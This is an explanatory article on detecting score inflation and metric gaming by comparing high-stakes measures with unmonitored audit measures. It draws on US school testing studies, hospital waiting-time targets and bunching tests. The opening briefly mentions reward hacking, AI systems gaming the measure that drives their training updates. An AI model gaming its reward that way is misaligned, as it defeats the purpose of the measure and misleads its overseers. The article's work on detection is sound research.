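# Detecting the onset of metric gaming by comparison with unmonitored indicators

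## Why gaming leaves traces outside the target measure

Suppose a school must raise its pupils' scores on the state mathematics test or close. Over three years those scores climb steeply, while the pupils' scores on a different mathematics test, given without warning and with no consequences, stay flat.

At most one of these tests is a good guide to how much mathematics the pupils have learned. The state test is the target measure, which determines rewards, sanctions or, for an AI system, training updates. The surprise test is an audit measure, or unmonitored indicator, which is a second measure of the same quality with no consequences for the school. Gaming is raising the target measure in ways that do not raise the quality it stands for. Score inflation is the part of a gain on the target measure that reflects no gain in that quality, and the onset is when gaming begins to add to the target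 measure. Schools, hospitals, companies and AI developers all have this problem, and AI developers call their version reward hacking.

A large, poor urban school district in the United States came close to the imagined case in the late 1980s. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) describes the district without naming it. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the paper calls Test C, and then switched to a similar one, Test B. It published each school's median score in grade equivalents, a scale on which 3.7 is the national midpoint for third-graders in spring. When the tests changed, the median school's mathematics score fell from 4.25 to 3.7, and by 1990 it was back up to 4.3. That year the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months of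 schooling below its 1986 result on the same test. After adjusting for the different ages of the two tests' norms, the researchers put it about six months below its own score on Test B.

Low effort on a test that did not count is a poor explanation for the pupils' lower scores. Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, also without consequences, a few weeks after the official sitting, and the scores were within one academic month of the official ones. But practice from the first sitting may have hidden some of the effect of low effort. The reading results were less clear, because scores on Test B never recovered after the switch, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests.

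### Improvement, narrowing and falsification

A steep rise in a score after someone attaches stakes to it is not in itself a sign of gaming, because the work may have improved. Teachers may spend more time on instruction, work harder or find better methods, which is what advocates of test-based accountability hope for (Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*). Hospitals can respond in the same way. When the English health service set a four-hour limit on emergency-room waits, waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and a study of all 155 hospitals found no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted (Kelman and Friedman, 2007, *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*).

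Narrowing is a shift of effort towards what the measure covers. New York's eighth-grade algebra standards included one on angles formed by parallel lines and another on representing numerical information in several ways. Koretz reports that over four years the state tested the first six times and never tested the second. A teacher who notices this can stop teaching the second. The pupils still learn about angles, but their scores overstate their grasp of algebra. A more extreme form, which Koretz calls coaching, exploits incidental features of the questions. Four of five New York questions on scientific notation showed four numbers written with powers of ten and asked for the largest. A pupil can usually answer such questions by picking the biggest exponent, without knowing what an exponent is.

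Falsification changes the record without changing the work. For example, a teacher might change wrong answers on students' answer sheets, or a nurse might log a patient as discharged while the patient is still in the emergency department.

Falsification fits the definition of gaming given above. Narrowing fits it only to the extent that the score rises by more than the quality does. Koretz points out that some narrowing is legitimate, because a teacher may move time to the parts of a subject that matter most. Taking hours from music to teach more mathematics may be a poor choice, but it doesn't make the mathematics scores misleading.

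Other writers define gaming differently. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, count any reduction of performance where targets do not apply, which would include the lost music lessons. Some economists use a narrower definition. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, keep the word for unproductive actions that raise the measure, and treat useful effort in the wrong proportions as a separate kind of distortion. Writers also disagree about falsification. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, report that many authors class it as cheating and reserve "gaming" for creative classification, but they themselves treat cheating as one form of gaming. These differences matter when comparing studies, because a finding of "no gaming"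 under a restrictive definition may be compatible with a good deal of narrowing.

Bevan and Hood list four situations that look identical to a central authority when the reported figures meet the target, so an investigator needs other information to tell them apart. All may be well. The organisation may have met the target by neglecting what nobody measures. It may have met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, as when English primary care trusts, told that general practitioners must see patients within 48 hours, refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Or it may have missed the target and manipulated the data.

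### A model of the two measures

The reasoning is easier to check in symbols. Let M be the target measure, A the audit measure, Q the quality that both are supposed to reflect, and G the contribution of gaming:

M = Q + G + noise

A = cQ + noise

The number c is the carry-over rate, the share of an honest gain on the target measure that would also appear on the audit measure. The gap is the change in M minus the change in A, on a common scale. (A usual way to get a common scale is to divide each test's change in mean score by the standard deviation of its scores.) Writing Δ for a change between two dates, and holding c fixed, subtraction gives:

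gap = ΔG + (1 − c)ΔQ + noise

So the gap grows when gaming grows, but it also grows with honest improvement whenever c is below 1. If c falls from c₀ to c₁, the second term becomes (1 − c₁)ΔQ and the gap increases by a further (c₀ − c₁) times the starting level of Q, even without any gaming.

A carry-over rate below 1 is normal, because two tests of one subject never cover exactly the same material. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) did not expect gains on the Texas state test to match those on the national test, but the disparity they found was far too large to ignore. Tests can also diverge when little is at stake. Koretz mentions that in the 1970s Iowa pupils' scores declined nearly twice as fast on one standardised test as on another that the same cohorts took a grade later.

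*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) roughly defines score inflation as gains on high-stakes exams that outpace gains on low-stakes ones. This definition is risky because differences between the tests can also produce such a gap. In the paper's Texas analysis, differences in skills and format accounted for the extra fourth-grade gains, but not for the eighth-grade trend. Even the fourth-grade result is ambiguous, since teachers who drilled the skills and formats most common on the state test would produce the same pattern as an innocent mismatch between the tests.

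In the model, narrowing is part of G. Suppose a subject has two equally important halves and the target test covers only the first. If a teacher shifts effort from the second half to the first, pupils might gain 10 points on the first and lose 10 on the second. M rises by 10 and Q does not change, so G is 10, even though every answer is honest. Scores on an audit test that samples both halves stay flat. Scores on an audit test that covers only the first half also rise by 10, so that test does not detect the narrowing. The model's strongest assumption is that G does not appear in the equation for A. This holds only if the audit measure differs from the target measure in the respects that people exploit.

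### Why a shift in the relation is the sign of onset

Take a school with a carry-over rate of 0.6, and ignore noise. The authorities attach stakes to the target measure after year 3.

| Year | Stakes | Q (hidden) | G (hidden) | M | A | Rise in M | Rise in A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 50 | 0 | 50 | 30 | – | – | – |
| 2 | no | 55 | 0 | 55 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | no | 60 | 0 | 60 | 36 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
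| 4 | yes | 65 | 5 | 70 | 39 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | yes | 70 | 10 | 80 | 42 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

An outsider sees only the target, M, and the audit, A. In both year 2 and year 3, the audit gains 3 points for every 5 on the target. From year 4 the audit still gains 3 points a year, but the target gains 10. If c is still 0.6, those 3 points correspond to 5 points of real improvement on the target, and the other 5 points of the target's gain are score inflation. The onset of gaming therefore falls between the year 3 and year 4 tests.

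An analyst who had no data from before the stakes, and who assumed that honest gains carry over to the audit in full, would have put the inflation at 7 points a year. The same assumption would have implied that the school was gaming the test in years 2 and 3, when nobody cared about the result. The size of the gap isn't enough to identify gaming either. A real improvement of 17.5 points in one year would also open a gap of 7, but the audit would then rise by 10.5 points and the ratio would stay at three to five. The measure is imperfect even before anyone has a reason to game it, but gaming changes how it relates to everything else that depends on the same quality.

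However, the visible numbers in the table would be exactly the same if G were zero throughout, Q had really reached 70 and then 80, and c had fallen to 0.557 and then 0.525. This could happen if the curriculum moved towards topics that the audit test leaves out, or if pupils tried less and less hard on that test. (Klein and colleagues note that weak motivation on a test without stakes does not distort comparisons of gains as long as it stays about constant.) Distinguishing falling carry-over from rising gaming therefore requires outside knowledge about c, or a comparison group that faces no stakes, in addition to the two series of scores.

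Goodhart's law, which Bevan and Hood quote from the economist Charles Goodhart's work on British monetary policy, states that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people now use the name more loosely, for any metric that people have optimised past the point of usefulness. The original wording is more helpful here because it concerns a relation that held and then stopped holding. The test designer E. F. Lindquist had already made much the same prediction in 1951, warning in a passage that Koretz reprints that continued use of a test would itself reduce the correlation between scores and what the test was for.

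In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke (2004) estimate the correlation between a performance measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the organisation starts to use the measure for incentives. They take a fall in the correlation as evidence of gaming, and data from a public-sector organisation fitted the hypothesis. The published version is titled *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008). Sloof and van Praag describe its evidence of distortion, from agencies running a federal job-training programme, as weak. They also explain why a measure that correlates well with the goal beforehand can still become distorted once it is used for incentives. For example, client satisfaction may be a good indicator of a salesperson's performance until a bonus depends on it, because the salesperson can then raise satisfaction by offering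 discounts.

Sloof and van Praag ran the test on companies that had begun to pay executives by Economic Value Added, a measure of profit after a charge for capital, and concluded that the measure was distorted and open to gaming. The measure's correlation with the share price could also fall without gaming. A company may adopt a measure because it has recently tracked the share price unusually well, and an unusually high correlation tends to fall back by itself. To account for this, they compared adopters with similar companies that had not adopted the measure.

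The correlation between M and A and the gap between them detect different patterns of gaming. If every school in a state inflates its scores by the same 5 points, the gap widens by 5 points everywhere, but the correlation across schools does not change. If some schools inflate a lot and others not at all, and the amounts are unrelated to quality, the correlation falls. Koretz reports that inflation in practice varies between schools, which gives some support for using the correlation test.

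Gaming need not begin when stakes are attached to a measure. From 2009, New Zealand required hospitals to deal with 95% of emergency patients within six hours, and Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming grew between 2009 and 2012, after the hospitals had made their real gains. One reason was that hospitals opened or enlarged short-stay units, where staff could move patients who were about to breach the limit. Courty describes a cycle in the American job-training programme in which local managers learned to game a measure, the federal agency noticed and rewrote it, and the managers learned to game it again. Each revision can bring a new onset of gaming, with its own detection delay, the time between the onset and the first alarm.

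### Three kinds of trace

The trace discussed so far is a change over time in how the target and audit measures move together. To find it, an analyst needs both measures at several dates, for the same people or comparable samples, preferably starting before stakes were attached to the target. Such data are scarce. The American national test that researchers most often use as an audit does not provide scores for individual schools and, as Klein and colleagues note, skips some years, subjects and grades. It can reveal gaming at the state level, as it did in Kentucky and Texas, but it cannot show when gaming began in a single school.

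Gaming may also distort the distribution of results. When a reward depends on passing a threshold, people have reason to push results just over it and little reason to push further. This can produce bunching, an excess of results just on the favourable side of the threshold compared with a smooth distribution. Detecting bunching doesn't require an audit measure, but it does require finely recorded individual results, rather than averages or pass rates, and a defensible estimate of the distribution without the threshold. Tenbensel and colleagues took the share of admitted patients with a recorded stay in the last quarter-hour before the six-hour limit and subtracted the average share in the quarter-hours on either side. In 2009 only one of four hospitals showed an excess, which was small, and that hospital had set itself a six-hour target a year early. By 2012 three hospitals had an excess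 of around 4 percentage points and the fourth more than 8. Some of those patients may really have left at five hours and fifty minutes because staff hurried, so bunching shows that people responded to the threshold but not how they did it.

The remaining kind of trace lies inside individual answers or records, in patterns that honest work would rarely produce, such as the answer strings that exposed cheating teachers in Chicago. Finding these patterns requires each pupil's answer to each question, or each patient's logged time to the minute. Of the patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should have a stay of exactly 360 minutes, which was the limit in New Zealand. In one of the hospitals there, the proportion reached 24% in 2011. Such patterns mainly reveal falsification. They will usually miss narrowing, because a pupil who has studied only half the subject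 still answers the questions on that half honestly, and only a test of the other half will show what is missing.

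## Gains on a high-stakes test that a low-stakes test does not show

Most evidence of score inflation in schools comes from subtracting the gain on an audit test from the gain on the target test. The hard part is choosing which two gains to compare, because a careless choice can falsely indicate inflation or hide real inflation.

### From two gains to an estimate

In the United States, the audit test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in every state. Its content follows a national consensus about what pupils should learn, rather than one state's standards. Trained administrators give the test instead of the pupils' own teachers. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more of a subject than one pupil could complete. Schools face no consequences for their pupils' results, but states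 and large districts are publicly compared, and the test may stop being a good audit if it acquires stakes.

Researchers mostly compare the two gains in standard deviations (SD) of pupils' scores rather than in pass rates, because the change in a pass rate also depends on where the pass mark is set. If scores follow a normal curve, a gain of 0.1 SD raises the pass rate by 4 percentage points when the pass mark is at the average score, but by only 0.6 points when it is two SD higher. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* reports that, in eighth-grade reading, the average difference between states' own proficiency rates and their NAEP rates grew from 18 percentage points in 2019 to 19 in 2024. This increase is hard to interpret because the pass marks differ and several states changed their tests in recent years.

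The two tests should also cover the same kind of pupils over the same years. A 1999 audit in Texas failed to ensure this. The state's education agency gave a commercial test, the Metropolitan Achievement Tests, to a sample of pupils, who scored slightly above the national norm in most subjects. But Klein and colleagues point out that each school picked the classrooms and pupils who would take it. The agency did not report how those pupils had done on the state test, so nobody could check whether they were typical.

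Matching years is difficult because states keep changing their tests. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024 and could use a trend only if the state had kept the same scale and pass marks throughout. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests for the Common Core curriculum standards, only 34 of 204 trends qualified. Analysts who screen trends this way may look hardest at those that differ most from NAEP, and so remove the gaps they want to measure. To avoid this, the researchers mixed large discrepancies with small ones and reviewed the documents without knowing which were which. They found a few previously undetected test changes, all among the large discrepancies.

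With two comparable gains in hand, the estimate follows from the model in the previous section. An audit gain of ΔA implies a real gain of ΔA/c on the target, where c is the carry-over rate, so:

inflation = ΔM − ΔA/c

Suppose the target gain is 0.40 SD and the audit gain is 0.10. If c is 0.8, the real gain is 0.125 and inflation is 0.275. If c is 0.25, the real gain is 0.40 and there is no inflation.

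Both gains are also measured with error. NAEP's error comes mainly from sampling, since it typically tests about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade. Sampling matters little for the state test because almost every pupil sits it, but its questions change from year to year, and only a limited set of shared questions links one year's scale to the next. States do not publish the resulting linking error. Reardon and colleagues estimated it from how much more a state's score changes varied across grades on the state test than on NAEP. For a two-year change, their figures imply a standard error of about 0.05 SD for NAEP and 0.06 SD for a state test.

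Applied to the example, those errors give the following margins, treating c as known:

| Carry-over rate c | Estimated inflation (SD) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | ± 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.275 | ± 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | ± 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | ± 0.39 |

A low carry-over rate c makes inflation harder to detect, because dividing by c magnifies both the audit's gain and its sampling error. Even at c = 1, an analyst with data from one state, one grade and one subject could not detect two-year inflation of less than about 0.15 SD. An analyst who repeats the comparison every year to catch the onset of inflation also needs a statistical test that accounts for the repeated comparisons.

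### Estimating the carry-over rate

One way to estimate c, or something close to it, is to compare the two tests where nobody is coaching for either. Koretz and colleagues did this in their 1991 district study. Besides bringing back the old test, they wrote a new one that matched the content of the current test, Test B, but not its format, with open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions that had more than one correct answer. They expected pupils everywhere to find it harder, so they first gave it in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one whose high-stakes test was not Test B, and used the results to put the new test on Test B's scale.

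Even after this adjustment, the district's pupils scored lower on the new test than on Test B, by 15 percentile points (seven academic months) in mathematics and 7 points (three months) in reading. The adjustment should have removed the difference if format alone made the new test harder. This comparison assumes that the new test suited the curriculum equally well in all three districts.

The spread of gains across states offers another route. The variances in *Two Watches* allow a rough bound on c, although the paper does not calculate one. Assume that inflation in a state is unrelated to its real improvement. Then the slope of NAEP changes on state-test changes is too low an estimate of c, because some of the spread in the state changes is inflation, which has no counterpart on NAEP:

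slope = c × Var(ΔQ) / (Var(ΔQ) + Var(ΔG)) ≤ c

Dividing the variance of NAEP changes by their covariance with state changes errs in the other direction, because NAEP changes include some movement that the state tests do not share. For 2015 to 2024, excluding the pandemic interval, the error-corrected variance of NAEP changes is 0.0016 and the covariance is 0.0021. The variance of state changes is between 0.0039 and 0.0049, depending on the linking error. c is therefore between about 0.43 and 0.78, and inflation in the example is between 0.17 and 0.27.

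The bounds rest on an assumption, and c could be higher than 0.78 if the states that improved most also had the most score inflation. Still, the bounds suggest that a carry-over rate of 1, which an analyst assumes by subtracting one gain from the other, is too high when NAEP is the audit test. They also suggest that 0.25, the rate needed to explain the example's whole gap without inflation, is too low for an ordinary pair of tests.

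Critics often raise the content problem without estimating c. A reviewer in Nonpartisan Education Review objects to a comparison of a commercial test, the Stanford, with a later Texas state test because the Stanford's questions are proprietary, so the researchers could not match the content. They relied instead on an earlier study of a different grade and an older Texas test, in which standards common to both tests covered only 61% of the questions. That overlap is a reason to expect c to be below 1, but it isn't an estimate of c, because a pupil who learns fractions properly may also do better on ratio questions that aren't on the state test.

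### A district's former test

Content is less of a problem when the audit test is one that the same district recently used for accountability. In the main part of the 1991 study, third-graders took such a test, Test C, four years after the district had dropped it. The school medians in the previous section mix two comparisons that are worth separating.

Between 1986 and 1990, the median school's reading score on Test C fell by about four academic months, as much as its mathematics score. The 1986 scores were probably inflated, because the district had been publishing Test C scores and teachers had had time to get used to the test. Some or all of the fall may be that inflation disappearing once nobody taught to the test, so the fall does not show that pupils had learned less by 1990.

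The comparison within 1990 is cleaner because the same pupils, roughly 750 in 34 schools, took both tests. The median pupil's national percentile was 67 on Test B and 51 on Test C in mathematics, 48 and 35 in vocabulary, and 42 and 38 in reading. Reading showed no difference on the grade-equivalent scale. The researchers had expected more inflation in mathematics, where earlier national data also showed more of it.

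The gap between Test B and Test C varied widely among the 36 schools. In mathematics, one school scored three years and three months lower on Test C than on Test B, and five schools scored at least a year lower. Five schools did better on Test C, by about three months at most. Part of this spread comes from Test B's grade-equivalent scale, which stretches out high scores. But a fixed scale would not explain why the highest-scoring schools had pulled further ahead of the others each year since 1987, and the authors suspected test preparation.

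Changes in minority enrolment cannot account for the overall fall in Test C scores, because minority enrolment hardly changed across the sample as a whole. In individual schools, the change between 1986 and 1990 ranged from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 23, and scores tended to fall more where it rose (the correlation in mathematics was −0.31). These changes do not affect the comparison of the same pupils on two tests.

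Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that lax test security, rather than high stakes, inflates scores. (The title refers to a finding from the 1980s that almost every American state reported itself above average, like the children in Garrison Keillor's fictional town.) He calls the evidence that high stakes are the cause "less than abundant", and notes that the 1991 study did not identify its district or tests.

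The complaint about anonymity is fair, because nobody outside the project can go back to the district and check. The researchers kept the district anonymous because many districts refused to take part, and one that had agreed withdrew weeks before the testing, fearing political damage if anyone identified it.

The security argument is easier to test. If teachers had seen the questions on Test B and drilled them, pupils should have done worse on a parallel form with different questions, but they did almost equally well on the one that the researchers had used to check pupils' effort. Leaked questions could explain the mathematics results only if the official sitting had given pupils practice worth about seven months of schooling. Familiarity with the style and content of Test B is a better explanation, since it would help pupils on both forms but not on Test C.

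High stakes and weak security can both contribute to the same score gains, because high stakes give teachers a motive to inflate scores and weak security makes it easier. Separating their effects requires something closer to an experiment, such as a controlled retest of suspected classrooms.

### Texas in the 1990s

Texas gave its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to pupils in most grades from 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate, and their scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes teachers' pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". For fourth-grade reading, Klein and colleagues could compare TAAS and NAEP over exactly the same four years, 1994 to 1998.

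White pupils gained 0.31 SD on TAAS and 0.13 SD on NAEP, a gap of 0.18. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on TAAS, up to 0.49 SD, while pupils of colour gained 0.15 SD on NAEP, so the gap was about 0.34 for the group with the largest TAAS gain.

How much of this was inflation again depends on c. For white pupils, estimated inflation falls to zero at c = 0.42, close to the lower bound calculated above from recent data. For the group that gained 0.49, it falls to zero only at c = 0.31, and at c = 0.78 it would be 0.30. Carry-over may have been different in Texas in the 1990s, so the bounds are only a guide. Klein and colleagues describe the TAAS gains as "several times larger", but the reading result for white pupils is less secure than that phrase suggests.

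In mathematics, the NAEP results covered 1992 to 1996, while the TAAS results covered 1994 to 1998. Fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 SD on NAEP, well above the national gain, and even more on TAAS. If much of the real improvement came between 1992 and 1994, only the NAEP results would include it, and the true gap between the tests would be wider than it appears. If much of it came after 1996, the true gap would be narrower. Eighth-graders made very large gains on TAAS, but on NAEP they did only slightly better than eighth-graders elsewhere.

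Jacob examined individual questions to see whether differences between the tests could explain this. NAEP includes questions that pupils answer in their own words, and many of its multiple-choice questions require or permit a calculator, ruler or protractor. Neither difference explained the faster rise on TAAS. Even when he accounted more fully for skills and formats, the eighth-grade trend remained unexplained. The eighth-grade mathematics gap is therefore the hardest part of the Texas evidence to dismiss as a difference in test content, although the years do not match exactly.

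Low effort on NAEP does not explain much of the difference in gains either, unless pupils' effort fell between the two years. If it fell by enough to lower NAEP scores by 0.05 SD, the inflation estimate would be too high by 0.05/c.

A ceiling on the target test biases the estimate downwards. In a separate sample of Texas fifth-graders, two-thirds of them on free or reduced-price lunches, 9% answered at least 95% of the TAAS mathematics questions correctly. Pupils like these had little room to improve, so the ceiling would have held down the measured TAAS gain. On NAEP, the difference between white and black pupils' average scores was large and grew slightly, while on TAAS it shrank to about half the NAEP figure. Some of that narrowing may also have been an artefact of the ceiling, because white pupils were more likely to reach the top of TAAS.

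Changes in which pupils took the tests could have either widened or narrowed the gap between TAAS and NAEP gains. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities while the rest of the country was excluding fewer, and that more Texas pupils were repeating grades or dropping out. They point out that this would exaggerate the NAEP gains, which would mean that the TAAS gains were even more inflated than they appeared. But holding weak pupils back also raises the TAAS average for the grade they would have been in.

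The sample of fifth-graders came from a study of 20 schools, whose results had prompted Klein and colleagues to do the statewide analysis. About 2,000 pupils took TAAS in spring 1997. A few weeks later they took a multiple-choice science test, an open-ended mathematics test and a science test with practical experiments. Among individual pupils, TAAS scores correlated moderately with scores on the other three tests (0.42 to 0.53). Averaging scores by school normally raises such correlations because it removes noise, and it did raise the correlations among the other three tests, to between 0.71 and 0.88. But the correlations between TAAS and those tests fell to between −0.07 and 0.21.

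The sample had only twenty schools, which were not chosen to represent Texas. School averages on the two mathematics tests correlated at 0.02, with a rough 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.46. Averages on open-ended mathematics and multiple-choice science correlated at 0.78, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.91. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the contrast, at least within this sample. Score inflation that varied from school to school could produce it. Schools with more poor pupils usually scored lower on the three other tests, but on TAAS the schools with the most and the fewest poor pupils both scored higher than those in the middle. Without results from before TAAS had stakes, however, nobody can tell whether the relation between the tests was ever normal.

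### Kentucky and the excluded pupils

Teachers in Kentucky provided a different kind of evidence. Scores on the state's 1990s assessment, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), rose steeply. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, surveyed teachers about the reasons. The teachers said they had changed their instruction broadly as well as preparing pupils specifically for the test. But they credited the first gains in their schools much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

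That is opinion rather than measurement, although teachers had little to gain by playing down their own success. Koretz and Barron then examined how far the gains reflected real learning in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Klein and colleagues list it among the studies that found score inflation or unwanted test preparation outside Texas.

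The audit measure can also exaggerate a gain, which makes inflation on the target look smaller than it is. This was a concern in Kentucky, where fourth-graders improved on the NAEP reading test between 1994 and 1998. The 1998 test left out some pupils with disabilities, which could have raised the average. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the NAEP gain was as large as first reported.

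This check used the state's own test to correct the audit. This can work even though the state test is usually the one suspected of inflation, because the check relies on it only to show how weak the excluded pupils' reading was compared with other pupils'. The result would be misleading if state test scores had been inflated much more for some of those pupils than for others.

### Fifty states since 2009

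The estimates from reardon and colleagues cover every state with usable data, in reading and mathematics at grades 4 and 8. This avoids relying on single states, which can be unusual and which researchers may study because their gains look suspicious. Across 628 pairs of two-year changes, excluding the pandemic interval, state-test scores rose by an average of 0.05 SD more than NAEP scores. Earlier work had put the figure at 0.08, both in Jacob's four states in the 1990s and across 26 states between 2003 and 2005. The samples are too different to establish that inflation has declined.

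| Period | Pairs of trends | Average NAEP change (SD) | Average state-test change (SD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | 133 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.068 |
| 2011–13 | 142 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.009 |
| 2013–15 | 26 | −0.033 | 0.053 | 0.086 |
| 2015–17 | 105 | −0.013 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| 2017–19 | 93 | −0.035 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| 2019–22 | 122 | −0.143 | −0.162 | −0.019 |
| 2022–24 | 129 | −0.006 | 0.044 | 0.049 |

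In every two-year period since 2013, the average NAEP score fell while the average state-test score rose. A low carry-over rate, c, cannot explain this, because when the audit change is negative, a smaller c implies a larger real decline and therefore more inflation. If the state gains were real, pupils must have got better at what the states test and worse at things that only NAEP tests. That could well have happened, but whether it is harmless depends on what the pupils stopped learning. The authors treat the gap as a description and say it is consistent both with inflation and with tests that properly follow each state's curriculum.

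The gap also fluctuates. It almost vanished in 2011–13 and reversed during the pandemic, when the interval was three years long. If teachers everywhere had inflated scores by a steady amount each year, the gap should have been steadier. Changes in curriculum or in test preparation could have caused the swings, and averages across states do not show which.

Linking error can make changes on the state tests and on NAEP look less closely correlated than they are. For the years since 2015, the correlation between true changes appears to be 0.58 if linking error is ignored, but is between 0.74 and 0.83 with a realistic allowance for it. An analyst who ignored linking error could therefore mistake ordinary imprecision in the state scores for a breakdown in the relation between the tests, which the previous section described as a possible sign of gaming. Linking error does not affect the estimated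 average gap, which stays at 0.047 SD however much error the model assumes.

### Audit questions inside the high-stakes test

NAEP does not produce scores for individual schools, and few districts will volunteer for the kind of audit done in 1991. In 2010 Koretz and Béguin proposed putting the audit inside the high-stakes test itself, a design they called a self-monitoring assessment. Most questions would be the usual kind, but a few would cover the same part of the curriculum in a way that teachers could not have predicted from earlier tests.

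Pupils could answer the scientific-notation questions in New York's state test by picking the biggest exponent. That trick would fail on an audit question that asked for the largest of 70 × 10³, 5 × 10⁴ and 0.6 × 10⁵. The answer is the first, which has the smallest exponent, so only a pupil who understands the notation is likely to get it right.

A poor result on that question alone would prove little, because an unfamiliar question may be harder. Comparing schools is more useful. Suppose pupils in one school get 80% of the usual questions right and 50% of the audit questions, a drop of 30 points, while pupils in another get 70% and 55%, a drop of 15. If the audit questions are equally hard for pupils in both schools apart from coaching, the larger drop suggests that the first school's score depends more on familiarity with the test. If the second school also coaches, the comparison understates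 the inflation in both.

This design addresses several of the objections to separate audit tests. The same pupils answer both kinds of question on the same day, so the populations match. They do not know which questions are for the audit, so they have no reason to try less hard on them. The content of the two kinds of question can also match much more closely than the content of a state test and NAEP does.

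But a handful of audit questions gives a noisy result for a small school. The audit questions also have to change every year. Texas published its questions after each sitting, and under that policy teachers would soon have pupils practise any audit question. The method also misses some kinds of gaming. A teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets after the test can correct the audit answers too, so the difference between the two sets of questions may look normal.

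## Excess results just past a threshold

On an exam with a pass mark of 65, a pupil who scores 64 and a pupil who scores 30 both fail. A teacher who wants more passes can get the first pupil through by finding one more mark in an essay, but would have to rewrite the second pupil's whole paper. A pupil with 70 needs no help. Gaming therefore concentrates on results that would narrowly miss, and it moves them only as far as necessary. This leaves too few results just below the pass mark and too many at or just above it. With a deadline, the excess comes just before the limit and the shortfall just after.

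To measure this bunching, an analyst has to estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the threshold.

### Counting the excess

Economists developed the usual procedure to study taxpayers who keep their reported income just below the point where a higher tax rate starts. The analyst counts results in narrow bins and marks off a window around the threshold where people might have moved results. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the bins outside the window and extends it across the window. The excess is the sum of observed minus predicted counts on the favourable side of the threshold, and the missing results are the sum of predicted minus observed counts on the other side.

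Suppose 10,000 pupils take an exam with a pass mark of 65, and teachers recheck papers that score 60 to 64, so the window is 60 to 65. In this invented example, a straight line fits the counts outside the window well enough (predicted count = 10 × score − 350).

| Score | Observed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 223 | 220 | +3 |
| 58 | 224 | 230 | −6 |
| 59 | 243 | 240 | +3 |
| 60 | 200 | 250 | −50 |
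| 61 | 180 | 260 | −80 |
| 62 | 160 | 270 | −110 |
| 63 | 150 | 280 | −130 |
| 64 | 150 | 290 | −140 |
| **65** | 790 | 300 | +490 |
| 66 | 308 | 310 | −2 |
| 67 | 324 | 320 | +4 |
| 68 | 328 | 330 | −2 |

There are 510 missing results below the pass mark and 490 extra ones at it. If teachers only moved pupils across the pass mark, the true numbers are equal and the difference is noise, so the average, 500, is a reasonable estimate of how many results they moved. That is 5% of all papers, and 37% of the 1,350 that the line predicts between 60 and 64.

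The analyst can also check the window by comparing the number of missing results with the excess. If the window had started at 62, the fit would have included the depleted counts at 60 and 61, which would have pulled the line down. The estimate of missing results would have dropped to 335 and the excess would have risen to 502, a mismatch large enough to suggest that the window was too narrow.

### Testing for a jump

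Sometimes the question is only whether the distribution breaks at the threshold. McCrary (2008) devised a test for this in *Manipulation of the running variable in the regression discontinuity design*. Regression discontinuity is a common way to estimate a programme's effect by comparing people who barely qualified for it with people who barely missed. The comparison fails if people can choose which side they land on, and McCrary wanted a way to detect signs of this.

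His test begins with a very fine histogram in which no bin straddles the threshold. The analyst then smooths the histogram separately on each side, using a local straight-line fit that gives most weight to the bins nearest the threshold. This gives two estimates of the density (the share of results per unit of the scale) at the threshold, f₊ from above and f₋ from below. The test statistic is the difference in their logarithms, divided by its standard error:

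θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

standard error = √[(4.8 / nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

Here n is the number of results and h is the bandwidth, the distance from the threshold within which the smoothing uses data. Suppose the density is 3% of results per point just above the pass mark and 2% just below, and the bandwidth is 5 points, so θ is 0.41. With 10,000 results the standard error is 0.09, and the jump is far too large to be chance. With 1,000 results the standard error is 0.28, and the same jump could easily be noise. A single school would rarely have enough pupils for the test to be much use.

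The jump test doesn't need a curve that bridges the gap, so it avoids the most doubtful step in the excess calculation. But it doesn't estimate how many results people moved, and it depends on the bandwidth, which McCrary recommends choosing by eye with an automatic rule as a guide.

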